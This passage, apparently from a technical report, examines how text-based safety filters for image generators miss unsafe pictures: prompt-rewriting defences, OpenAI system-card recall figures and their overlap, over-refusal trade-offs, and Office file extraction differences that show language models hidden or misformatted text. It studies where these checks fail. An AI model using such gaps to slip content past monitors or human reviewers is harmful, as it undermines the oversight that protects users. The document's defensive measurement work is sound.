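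The text encoder may not be the only cause of failures on negated prompts. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in another setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Still, a better representation of "not red" would plausibly help little if the generator never learned to use it.

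A cautious safety rewriter may add exclusions to a prompt. Suppose it turns "a famous singer on a stadium stage" into "a singer who does not look like any real celebrity". A text filter would treat the exclusion as a sign of compliance, but the image model might respond mostly to the words "singer" and "celebrity". In that case, the picture would be no safer even though the request looked safer.

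Positive wording can avoid the problem. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) split each caption and leave CLIP unchanged. For "a kitchen with no toaster", their program measures how well the picture matches "a kitchen", then measures the evidence for a toaster and lowers the score if that evidence is strong. Accuracy on one set of NegBench questions rose from 24.8% to 82.4% with one version of CLIP. The method got its best results by comparing the four answers with one another, which a filter facing a single prompt could not do. It also improved image search without this comparison.

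A filter can also avoid the mismatch by reading the encoder's output instead of the text. *InGuard* (2026) classifies prompts by the generator's embeddings and later checks a rough estimate of the unfinished picture. Its safety rate was 97.9% to 98.8% across five openly available generators.

### Training a rewriter to be safe

A rewriter can change a picture by accident, but developers can also use one deliberately to make risky pictures less likely. In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed POSI, the first such system that needed no access to the generator's internals.

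They started with prompts from I2P, a public collection that tends to produce inappropriate pictures, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a cleaner version of each. This gave 3,390 pairs. A small language model learned to turn the first member of a pair into the second. It then practised by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a numerical reward. For each rewritten prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew pictures, and the reward had three parts:

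- Safety was worth 5 × (1 − f), where f is an image classifier's confidence that the picture is inappropriate.
- Alignment was the CLIP similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt, capped at 0.31.
- A penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from what it had learned from the pairs.

The training signal came from pictures, even though the finished rewriter takes only text as input. Safety counted for far more than alignment, since lowering f by 0.1 earned 0.5 points, more than the maximum for alignment. Wu and colleagues measured alignment against the rewritten prompt rather than the user's original because this made training more stable. A picture could therefore get full marks for alignment while leaving out part of what the user had asked for.

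The test used 300 other prompts from I2P, 50 in each of six categories such as violence and harassment, with ten pictures per prompt. Two automatic classifiers flagged 49% of the pictures without POSI and 24% with it. On 30 especially risky prompts built from templates, the share fell from 72% to 26%. One of those classifiers had also supplied the reward, so Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different one, and the share fell from 25% to 13%. The similar proportional drop suggests that POSI had not merely learned to exploit the classifier used for its reward.

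Training on the GPT-3.5 pairs alone lowered the rate only to 38%. The prompts in those pairs looked clean to a language model, but the generator still made inappropriate pictures from many of them. Practice with real pictures accounted for more than half of the improvement. The finished rewriter also cut the rate on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had not trained with, from 45% to 25%.

### Looking at the picture before rewriting again

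POSI rewrites prompts without checking the picture that a particular user will get. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prompt that looks safe may therefore still produce a harmful picture, and that a prompt that already gave a safe picture may be rewritten unnecessarily.

Their system puts a vision-language model, which can read both text and images, in a loop with the generator:

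1. The generator draws a picture from the user's original prompt.
2. The refiner examines the prompt and the picture, and either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt.
3. If there is a new prompt, the generator draws again and the loop returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of rewrites.

For each picture in the training examples, GPT-4.1 had chosen whether to keep it or change the prompt. In the later practice stage, the refiner earned a reward for improving on the previous picture and a fixed bonus for keeping one, so it learned to rewrite only when the expected reward for improvement exceeded the bonus.

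On the I2P test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, one round of refinement reduced the share of flagged pictures from 49% to 18%, and up to three rounds reduced it to 13%, compared with 24% for POSI. But similarity to the user's original prompt, as measured by another model, fell from 0.233 after one round to 0.212 after three. Each round also requires generating another picture, which takes time and computing power.

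When the loop reaches its limit, the system returns the newest picture without examining it. The main version of the refiner, with 3 billion parameters, kept a picture in only 14.8% of cases even with three rounds. It therefore never examined most of the pictures in that test, and their low rate of violations came from better prompts rather than a final check. A version with 7 billion parameters kept a picture in 89.0% of cases and stayed closer to the user's request, with a slightly higher flagged rate of 16%. A product could easily add the missing check, but it would then need a rule for pictures that fail.

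### SPOT: the nearest safe prompt

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, begin with a limit that applies to every defence of this kind. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any one set of pictures. For any prompt,

new rate of unsafe pictures ≥ old rate − total variation distance between the new and old pictures.

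Suppose a generator draws something unsafe in 30 of 100 attempts at a prompt. Reducing this to 5 in 100 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.25 between the old and new distributions of pictures. This follows almost directly from the definition, because total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any set of pictures, and the unsafe pictures are one such set. Safety therefore always involves changing the output for some prompts, and a good defence will confine the change to risky ones.

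Their system, which a later version of the paper calls SPOT, therefore looks for the nearest prompt that is safe enough. The operator sets a tolerance τ between 0 and 1. A language model proposes several small rewrites and estimates the risk u of each from its text. The system then picks the candidate with the lowest value of

J = d + α × max(0, u − τ),

where d is the angle between the embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts, and α sets how heavily excess risk counts.

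With invented values of τ = 0.1 and α = 5, a prompt for a gory battlefield with d = 0 and a risk of 0.5 has J = 2.0. The rewrite "A battlefield with wounded soldiers" might have d = 0.3 and a risk of 0.15, so J = 0.55. "Soldiers resting in a meadow" might have d = 0.9 and a risk of 0.05, so J = 0.9. The system chooses the wounded soldiers prompt because it keeps most of the original idea. Its risk is still above 0.1, so the search continues from there with new rewrites.

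Once the search ends, the generator draws a picture and a vision-language model scores it. The system accepts the picture if its score is within the tolerance and otherwise starts again, so the text estimate only saves time. In a trial with 1,000 risky prompts and a strict tolerance of 0.05, only 4.4% of pictures passed when the system did not rank the candidates first. Among the 1% of candidates whose text looked safest, 90.0% passed. Text is therefore very useful for choosing what to draw, but one in ten pictures from even the safest-looking prompts failed.

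Lee and colleagues tested SPOT with three versions of Stable Diffusion. On the newest, SDXL, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 49% to 3% on the collection they had used for tuning. On two other collections, it fell from 31% to 4% and from 47% to 2%. They measured these shares with the same two classifiers as the earlier studies, rather than with the model that accepts pictures inside SPOT.

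The paper's headline reductions are smaller because the baselines for SPOT are strong existing defences instead of an unprotected generator. The first version, from February 2026, reported relative reductions of 16.7% to 60.0%.

SPOT's clearest advantage is that it rarely changes harmless prompts. Given 3,000 ordinary photo captions as prompts, it left 97.7% unchanged, compared with 54.9% for iterative refinement and 25.9% for POSI. POSI's result is not surprising, since every pair it learned from contained a prompt that needed changing. SPOT's figure is probably flattering, because captions of everyday photos are far from borderline. Requests for war paintings or medical drawings would be a harder test.

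Lee and colleagues also ran SPOT on its own output. Converting a canonical form again should not change it, and SPOT left 77.9% of its rewritten prompts unchanged on the second pass and 90.6% on the third, which is quite stable for a language model.

The picture check works only while attempts remain. SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average and ran out of attempts for 3.6% of prompts. In the first version's pseudocode, the system then returns the last picture even though it failed the check. A service with strict rules would have to refuse at that point.

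The evidence for all three defences comes mainly from generators from 2022 and 2023, with automatic classifiers judging the results. Some prompts also still produce unsafe pictures. *DiSCO* (2026), a later defence that adjusts the end of a prompt based on what the generator produces, reduced the average rate of unsafe pictures under adversarial testing from 32.9% to 18.8%.

### When rewriting narrows the gap

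If the filter checks the user's original prompt but the generator receives a rewritten one, the filter never checks the rewriter's changes. Checking the rewritten prompt instead solves this, but the rewrite can hide what the user wanted. Suppose one user names a real singer, another asks for an invented one, and the rewriter turns both requests into "a singer on a stadium stage". A filter that reads only the rewritten prompt must treat them alike. That is fine if the picture depends only on that prompt. In a chat product, however, the generator may also have access to the conversation or an attached photograph, so it could still depict the real singer.

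When a model rewrites a prompt, the semantic gap between the filter and the generator depends on how much the new prompt leaves unspecified. "A celebrated vocalist bathed in golden light" adds scenery to the original request but doesn't describe the singer's face, and "celebrated" may make the generator more likely to produce a famous one. "A singer in her fifties with cropped grey hair, a round face and thick green glasses" specifies much more of her appearance. It also describes only what should appear in the picture, and image models follow such descriptions better than exclusions. A filter can therefore predict the picture more accurately from this prompt, which narrows the gap.

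Adding glasses also changes the request, since the user never mentioned them. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an open image model with its own rewriter, argues that a rewriter should translate the user's intent without embellishing it, and should never do worse than the original prompt. This conflicts with safety when the request is vague, because the rewriter has to add details to make the picture predictable. When the request is already specific and harmless, the two aims agree, and it is usually best to leave the prompt unchanged.

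## How large is the gap in a deployed image generator, and how is it measured?

Researchers tested the rewriting defences mostly in their own experiments on older generators. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives unusually detailed figures for a product in everyday use. These figures can be used to calculate how often a check on the prompt misses a forbidden picture that a check on the picture would catch.

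### How OpenAI ran the test

Like DALL·E 3, ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a prompt layer that checks requests and an image layer that checks finished pictures. Users can choose between an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image.

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category its policy covers, such as violence and sexual content. In instant mode, 3,112 prompts produced 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules. For the pictures that did, OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught them.

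In normal use, no image is generated from a prompt that the prompt filter blocks, so nobody learns whether the image would have broken the rules or whether the image filter would have blocked it. In its test, OpenAI generated the image anyway and recorded both filters' decisions for the same case.

The results depend on the grader. Repeated judgements reduce random errors. If each judgement were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, at least six of ten would be right about 97% of the time. But ten judgements by one model probably share its blind spots. If the image filter has the same blind spots, the violations that both miss are not counted, and the filter's measured recall is too high.

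### What each layer caught

In instant mode, 685 of the 3,112 pictures (22.0%) violated policy. The prompt layer caught 529 of them (77.2% recall), the image layer caught 598 (87.3%), and at least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%).

Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more, for a total of 6,944 pictures. Of these, 464 (6.7%) violated policy. The prompt layer caught 222 of the violations (47.8%), the image layer caught 357 (76.9%), and at least one layer caught 406 (87.5%).

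The overlap between the two layers can be calculated from these totals. In instant mode, for example, both layers must have caught 529 + 598 − 658 = 469 pictures.

| Violating pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither layer caught | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

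The share of violations that only the image layer caught is a rough measure of the semantic gap. It is 18.8% in instant mode and 39.7% in thinking mode. In each of these cases, one filter accepted the prompt but another flagged the resulting picture.

This is only an estimate. Some of the 129 instant-mode cases may be ordinary classifier errors, but the 27 pictures that neither layer caught may include some whose prompts gave no sign of what the generator would draw.

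The prompt layer also caught pictures that the image layer missed, 60 of 87 in instant mode and 49 of 107 in thinking mode. A prompt can contain information that is hard to recover from a picture. If someone asks the imaginary picture service for a portrait of a little-known member of parliament by name, an image filter may not recognise the face, but a text filter can look up the name.

### Do the two layers miss the same pictures?

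A second filter adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. If the two layers failed independently, the share of violations that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. In instant mode the prompt layer missed 156 of 685 pictures and the image layer missed 87, so the expected number that both would miss is

685 × (156/685) × (87/685) ≈ 20.

For thinking mode the same calculation gives 464 × (242/464) × (107/464) ≈ 56. The actual numbers were 27 and 58.

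The layers' failures were therefore close to independent. Chance alone would produce an excess as large as the seven pictures in instant mode about one time in twenty, and the excess of two in thinking mode could easily be due to chance. If the prompt layer had missed every picture that the image layer missed, 87 violations would have gone undetected in instant mode instead of 27.

However, a combined total can hide differences between kinds of content. Both layers might do well on nudity and badly on political fakes, in which case their failures would coincide more often than if the layers were independent. OpenAI doesn't break down the overlap by category, so a developer who assumes the layers are nearly independent for a particular harm would be guessing.

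The thinking-mode figures also contain less information than 464 independent cases would. Several violating pictures may come from the same prompt, and if the prompt layer misses that prompt once, it will probably miss it every time. Some prompts may also count more heavily than others, since the total of 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112.

### Did reasoning widen the gap?

Prompt-layer recall fell from 77.2% in instant mode to 47.8% in thinking mode. Reasoning may have caused the drop, because a model that searches the web and plans a composition has many chances to add something that the prompt didn't contain.

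But the two recall figures describe different sets of pictures. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. If the model does this most reliably when a request is obviously forbidden, the remaining violations will come mainly from subtle requests, which are also the hardest for a prompt filter to catch.

If the thinking-mode results are scaled down to 3,112 pictures for comparison, the violations that the prompt layer would catch fall from 529 to about 99 (81%), and those it would miss fall from 156 to about 108 (30%). Thinking mode therefore produced fewer forbidden pictures from prompts that looked acceptable, but recall still fell because forbidden pictures from prompts that looked suspicious decreased much more.

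The image layer examines the finished picture, so earlier reasoning shouldn't make violations harder for it to detect. But its recall also fell, from 87.3% to 76.9%, which suggests that the remaining violations are harder to recognise in any form. The prompt layer's recall fell much further, and a harder set of pictures may not explain all of that drop.

Grader errors could also explain some of the drop. If the grader wrongly labeled one harmless picture in 200 a violation, that would add about 12 false violations in instant mode, less than 2% of the total, but about 32 in thinking mode, or 7%. Filters that correctly passed those pictures would be scored as having missed violations. When real violations are rare, even a small rate of mislabeling can lower measured recall considerably.

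The final results of the two modes were almost identical. The share of pictures that would reach the user in violation of policy is the rate at which the generator produces violations multiplied by the rate at which the filters miss them:

- Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87%, or 27 pictures in 3,112.
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%, or 58 pictures in 6,944.

Thinking mode produced violations less than a third as often as instant mode, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them. With only 27 undetected pictures, the true rate of undetected violations in instant mode could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.3%, so we cannot tell from this test which mode is safer. These results are for hostile prompts, and the rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

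Other companies' generators also differ in how much they rely on blocking. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an independent evaluation, included Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. *A Safety Report* describes Nano Banana Pro as using "implicit sanitization", which means it modifies prompts to make the images safer. Seedream tends either to block a request or to let it through, and when its filters fail, the results can be highly toxic. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the prompts and grading were different. But the contrast between the two generators supports the idea that a generator's own handling of a request determines how much is left for the filters to catch.

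### A comparison that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could learn much more by comparing the two modes prompt by prompt. Because the generator's results vary, it could run each prompt several times in each mode, say ten. For each prompt, it would record how many pictures violated policy and whether the prompt layer flagged the request.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks the picture service, which forbids likenesses of public figures, to draw a named film star. The prompt filter flags the request. Instant mode draws the star nine times in ten, but thinking mode does so one time in ten, because it usually substitutes an invented face. Many prompts like this would lower the filter's recall in thinking mode, because fewer of the violations would be easy to catch.

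The other prompt asks for a poster of whoever won last night's singing contest. The filter finds no name and passes it. Instant mode cannot look up the winner, so it draws ten invented faces. Thinking mode searches the web, finds photographs of the winner and draws a good likeness eight times. Here the reasoning has created a semantic gap that did not exist in instant mode.

The important number is therefore how many thinking-mode violations come from prompts that pass the filter and almost never cause a violation in instant mode. If there are hardly any, recall dropped because the mix of remaining violations changed. If there are many, reasoning has opened new gaps, even if it has closed others.

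This comparison is simplest if the prompt layer reads the user's original words, because then its verdict on a prompt should be the same in both modes. OpenAI doesn't say which text it scored. If the layer reads a version rewritten by the thinking model, OpenAI would also need to run the layer on the original. If the layer blocked the original but passed the rewrite, and the picture still violated policy, that would show that rewriting had hidden the problem.

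### Images 2.5 and 2.6

In September 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5, with two models called Sunburst and Flare. One of its safeguards analyzes the prompt and any attached images together to detect harmful edits. This addresses the gap in the space-suit request, where the sentence and the photograph are each harmless alone and a filter needs both to identify whose likeness the service is about to make.

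OpenAI also changed how it reports results. The card for Images 2.5 sorts every adversarial prompt into one of three outcomes instead of giving recall for each layer. Either the generator made a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the request, or an unsafe picture got through.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
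| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

OpenAI compared the models with an exact McNemar test, which suits two systems given the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the systems had different outcomes, and checks whether these favour one system more than chance would plausibly explain. If 12 prompts changed outcome, with 10 improving and 2 getting worse, the p-value would be about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 8 improving and 4 getting worse, it would be about 0.39.

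Both new models made safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0, and the safeguards blocked significantly fewer requests. But the rate of unsafe pictures shown was not significantly lower for either model, overall or in any category. The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% is encouraging but could be due to chance.

OpenAI made 60 such comparisons and did not adjust for their number. If nothing had changed, about three should look significant by chance. Twelve looked significant, though they come in pairs, because a rise in safe pictures almost always means a fall in blocks. None of the 12 involved unsafe pictures being shown.

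The table below breaks the results down by category to show where the protection comes from. The last column is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and shown shares, which roughly estimates the safeguards' combined recall.

| Sunburst, by category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
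| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The filters provided nearly all the protection against sexual content, and they worked well. For wrongdoing, the generator usually produced something safe, but the filters seem to have missed more than a fifth of the unsafe pictures. Sexual content is probably easier to recognise, since a picture that assists a crime may look like an ordinary diagram. The estimate may overstate the filters' success in every category, because the safeguards may have blocked some requests that would have produced safe pictures.

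Some categories are also small. The share of unsafe pictures about extremism fell from 2.56% to zero, but these percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, in which a single picture would account for the entire improvement.

The results also don't isolate the effect of judging prompts and attached images together, because OpenAI changed the generator and the safeguards at the same time and did not report a run with the combined analysis turned off. A separate score for requests with attachments would also help, since the analysis can't improve results on prompts that have no attached image.

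The same card shows how much a result depends on the test. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of prompts in the September test, up from 0.87% in April. OpenAI may have used harder prompts, a different grader or a different configuration. Sunburst's rate of 1.09% was lower than that of Images 2.0 in the September test, but comparing it with the April rate would suggest that safety had got worse.

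A fixed set of prompts can also miss problems that other people find. In June 2026 the BBC reported a safeguard failure in ChatGPT's image generator. According to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, the generator produced violent and sexualised pictures despite safeguards added after disclosures in January.

Images 2.6 followed in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The new version can make GIFs, which complicates measurement because a single frame may not show what the animation depicts. For example, a frame of two people with raised arms could come from a dance or a fight.

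*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that the video company Runway designed for live generation, in which users watch a video while the model is still making it. The system scans frames during the stream and stops the stream if it finds a problem. It then checks the whole video before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context. A test of animated output likewise needs verdicts on the complete animation, since a filter could classify every frame correctly and still miss what the sequence depicts.

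### Pictures that contain forbidden text

Image models can now draw long passages of readable text, so a picture may break the rules because of its words. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess pictures such as infographics on dangerous substances. In a few cases, the expert judged the content accurate enough that it might help a novice. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and applied it to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

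OpenAI tested the monitor that enforces this policy on 772 pictures in the risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are violations. OpenAI gave no figures for either measure, so outsiders can't tell how many pictures the monitor missed.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI converted existing language-model tests into image tasks and graded the answers the model drew. Neither new model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk, though OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. The method is useful for measuring semantic gaps in general because it scores the information in a picture instead of its appearance. A filter trained mainly to recognise nudity and blood could detect both reliably and still fail to interpret a chart.

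### What the recall figures leave out

The Images 2.0 results include no measure of over-refusal, which matters because a filter that blocked every request would have perfect recall. OpenAI reports how many of the 685 violating pictures the filters caught in instant mode, but not how many of the other 2,427 they would also have blocked.

Even that number would be hard to interpret, because all the prompts were attempts to obtain something forbidden. If a user asks for a gory scene and the generator draws a mild one, blocking the request may still be correct under the policy. Measuring over-refusal properly requires a separate set of requests that the policy allows.

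OpenAI (2025) measured over-refusal as well as safety when it tested GPT-4o's image generation, and found that letting the chat model refuse made the system safer but increased over-refusal. The adversarial results would mean 16 fewer unsafe outputs per 1,000 cases scored for safety and 85 more mistaken refusals per 1,000 cases scored for over-refusal. That trade could be sensible for images of child abuse but excessive for cartoon violence, so a single pair of scores for all categories isn't enough to set a policy.

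Thinking mode may be a better compromise than refusal, since it gives the user a safe picture instead of nothing. But if a history teacher asks for an illustration of a battlefield and gets soldiers resting in a meadow, a test that only counts refusals will record a success. A fuller evaluation would also check whether the picture shows what the user legitimately asked for.

### A test procedure for developers

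A developer with a smaller product can measure the gap in much the same way, and can avoid some of the ambiguities in OpenAI's figures. The work starts with logging. For every test request, the pipeline should save:

- the user's words and attachments
- each rewritten prompt, caption and tool call, in order
- the exact input that each filter received, and its verdict
- the finished picture
- the version and settings of every model.

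Without a record of the exact inputs, a developer who finds a bad picture can't tell whether the filter misjudged the right text or never received it. Each recorded verdict should include the stage and the reason. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the API refused to generate a picture of a surreal aerobics show that ChatGPT always made. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". This meant that the filter had blocked the picture after it was generated, so rewording the prompt would help only if it changed the picture. One complaint doesn't show how common such refusals are, but the error message is a good model for a log entry.

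Next, the developer should test every layer on the same cases. In a closed test environment, the developer can set the filters to record their results without blocking anything, so that each prompt leads to a picture that people or a separate model can grade. This gives a table like the one for Images 2.0, showing which pictures were caught by both layers, by only one or by neither. The developer should make a separate table for each category and record which prompt produced each picture, so that ten failures from one prompt aren't mistaken for ten different problems.

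Differential testing can then find the semantic gaps. In conventional software, this means giving two programs the same input and investigating every case where their outputs differ, as O'Connor did with his two parsers. An image generator produces a picture, so the grader has to turn that picture into a verdict before it can be compared with the filter's verdict. The developer then looks for prompts that the filter passed although the picture broke the rules, and for prompts that it blocked although the picture was harmless.

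The developer can separate semantic gaps from ordinary errors by rerunning the filter on each prompt it missed, this time with a description of the resulting picture. Suppose the filter passed 40 prompts that produced forbidden pictures. If it blocks 30 of them once it has the descriptions, those 30 misses came from a semantic gap and the other 10 were ordinary errors.

Each prompt needs several runs, because a prompt that produces 30 harmless pictures in a row could still produce forbidden ones nearly 10% of the time. A developer comparing two versions of a product would need roughly 4,700 independent prompts for each version to reliably detect a fall in the rate of unsafe pictures from 1% to 0.5%. Running both versions on the same prompts may reduce that number, which is a good reason to copy OpenAI's paired tests.

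The developer should also measure over-refusal on two further sets of permitted requests, one from everyday use and one close to the limits of the policy, such as medical drawings and war paintings. Even a low over-refusal rate matters because most requests are permitted. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 would produce forbidden pictures. Filters with a recall of 96% stop 960 of those. If they also block 1% of permitted requests, they refuse 9,990 of them, or about ten for every forbidden picture they stop.

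## What is lost when images, speech or documents are turned into text before the check?

When a user uploads a photograph, recording or document, many filters check only a text version produced by another program. This is cheap and lets developers reuse their existing text filters. According to Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, extracting text from an office document costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering its pages and having a vision-language model read them. But the filter can't check any detail that the conversion leaves out.

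Li divides extraction into three decisions, which also occur in other kinds of conversion. Selection determines which content goes into the text. Interpretation determines what value represents each piece of content, such as "5 December" or the number a spreadsheet stores for that date. Serialization determines the order of the content, which must be chosen because a page or slide has two dimensions and text has only one.

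### What each conversion can lose

A caption can describe only some of what is in a picture. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question that depended on where two elephants were in a picture. A general caption left out their positions, and the model answering from it got the question wrong. When the captioning model received the question along with the picture, its caption included the positions. A filter's captions can fail in the same way if the captioning model has no information about which details matter under the policy.

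Text recognition turns a picture of writing into characters. If a shopper has crossed out "eggs" on a handwritten list, the program may return "eggs" with no sign that it was crossed out.

A speech transcript usually records the words but not how someone said them. "You fed the cat" is a question if the speaker's voice rises at the end and a statement if it doesn't, but a transcript without punctuation is the same in both cases.

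A video filter may examine only a sample of frames. Suppose it takes one frame per second from a clip in which an actor winks for a third of a second while complimenting someone. The filter has a one-in-three chance of catching the wink, and without the wink the compliment seems sincere.

Whether such a loss creates a semantic gap depends on what the generator receives. If a voice model receives the recording but its filter receives only the transcript, two recordings with the same transcript give r(x) = r(y), and the filter must treat them alike. If the voice model also works from the transcript, it lacks the same information as the filter, but a person who heard the original still has that information. This difference between people and software matters for office documents because a person often checks them.

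### Thirty-one differences in Office files

A manager may open a spreadsheet in Excel, approve it and pass it to an AI assistant that reads it through a text extractor. The manager acts as the filter and judges what Excel displays, while the assistant acts on what the extractor returns. Li treats this as a parser differential, in which two programs read the same file differently, with a language model receiving the extractor's output.

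Word, Excel and PowerPoint files use a family of formats called Office Open XML. Each file is a compressed bundle of smaller files, with text in some and rules for displaying it in others. The specification is more than 5,000 pages long, so extractors unsurprisingly implement only part of it.

Li used source code analysis to help find the places in a file that can hold text. Li then put unique marker strings in these places, ran ten widely used open-source extractors on the files and searched the output for the markers. At 31 places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees.

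| | Exposes text a person can't see | Drops text a person can see |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

PowerPoint extractors mostly returned too much, including speaker notes, hidden slides and the internal names of shapes. Word extractors mostly left text out, and two of them dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers and footnotes. Excel extractors exposed hidden sheets and rows, and several omitted sheet names and the text in charts.

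No single program had all 31 problems. The four extractors that handle all three formats had between 13 (Docling) and 20 (Microsoft's markitdown). Li counted text as unseen whenever Office's default view hides it, so speaker notes are included even though the presenter reads them.

### A budget of $1,000 or 1,000,000

An extractor can also return a different value from the one a person sees in the cell. In Li's example, cell B9 of a budget stores the total, 1,000,000. The cell's number format ends in a comma, which makes Excel divide the number by 1,000 before displaying it, so a person who opens the file sees $1,000. Six of the seven extractors that handle spreadsheets returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika applied the format.

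People commonly use this format to present figures in thousands. Suppose the column is headed "$ thousands". A person would correctly take the displayed 1,000 to mean $1 million. But an extractor that returns the heading and the stored number gives the model "$ thousands" and "1,000,000", which together mean $1 billion. The stored number is accurate, but the heading fits it only when the display rule is applied.

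Adding up the column doesn't reveal the mistake, because the extractor returns the line items at their stored values too. To isolate the effect of extraction, Li gave three models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) only the extracted text of such a document and asked for the total due. Each answered 1,000,000 in all ten trials. Claude Opus 5.5 checked this total against the line items and found that they matched. When the text came from a version that stored the displayed total, each model answered $1,000 every time.

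Slides have a similar problem with order. PowerPoint stores the position of each text box, but the specification defines no reading order. Li made a slide with four boxes in two rows, which a person would read as A, B, C, D. Of the five extractors that handle slides, only Docling returned this order. Two returned C, A, D, B and the other two returned B, A, D, C. If the boxes contained the steps "mix", "bake", "cool" and "ice", those four extractors would put "cool" or "bake" before "mix".

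The features behind these differences are common in ordinary files. Li examined 2,229 files from a research corpus and national open-data portals. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a displayed value differed materially from the stored one. Footers appeared in 56% of Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of presentations, so a filter that flagged every file with such a feature would block many harmless ones.

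In tests of eight commercial chat assistants and coding agents in October 2026, every product sometimes gave answers that differed from what a person would see in the file. How a product read the file mattered more than which model it used.

### Rebuilding what a person sees

Li's defence, Prism, works out what a person would see and gives the model that text. Its faster component, the static interpreter, follows the display rules in the specification without drawing the document:

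1. It collects text, cells and other content from all the relevant parts of the file.
2. It removes whatever the default view hides.
3. It applies display rules, such as number formats.
4. It puts the remaining content in order and joins it into one text.

Step 3 turns the budget's stored 1,000,000 into the 1,000 that Excel displays. Step 1 picks up the footer in a Word document, which many extractors miss because the file stores it apart from the main text.

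The specification doesn't determine where everything appears on the page. Li gives the example of a paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with a floating text box that contains the word "not". Different programs may place the box differently, and if it lands just before "valid", it reverses the meaning of the sentence. For such content, Prism uses a render oracle, which draws the document with two programs, has a vision-language model read both images, and compares the results. Prism uses the reading order if the two results agree on it, and otherwise flags the passage as ambiguous.

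Prism recovered the human view in all of Li's original test documents and in 28 more with different values and wording. When Li asked the three models about those 28 documents, ordinary extraction misled them in all 84 answers, while Prism's text misled them in none. On slides, the oracle found the right order for all 14 layouts with a single clear one. Li designed both the defence and these documents, and the 28 cover only problems that the interpreter handles. The results are therefore good evidence that it applies its rules correctly, but weaker evidence about files nobody has anticipated.

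Prism can also check an existing extractor instead of replacing it. In this role it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%, though several of them contained real differences, such as text outside the visible area of a slide.

The interpreter takes about half a millisecond per document on average, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. The oracle takes about 12 seconds, so Prism's speed depends on how often it uses it. About 4% of the spreadsheets and 21% of the Word documents in Li's sample contained text boxes or drawing text. If all of those go to the oracle, the average time is about half a second for a spreadsheet and two and a half seconds for a Word document. Prism is slow for presentations because nearly all of them need the oracle.

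The interpreter does not yet cover chart text in Excel or the contents of PowerPoint slides, and Li's study excludes older Office formats and encrypted files. Barely legible text is harder to handle because whether a person can read it depends on how a program draws it, and Li has not yet tested the oracle on such text. Prism's removal of hidden content can also frustrate legitimate requests, such as when someone asks an assistant what the hidden rows of a budget contain.

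Prism is a form of canonicalization, and it works because Office files have a published specification. No equivalent standard specifies which details of a photograph belong in its caption.

### When a caption made models safer

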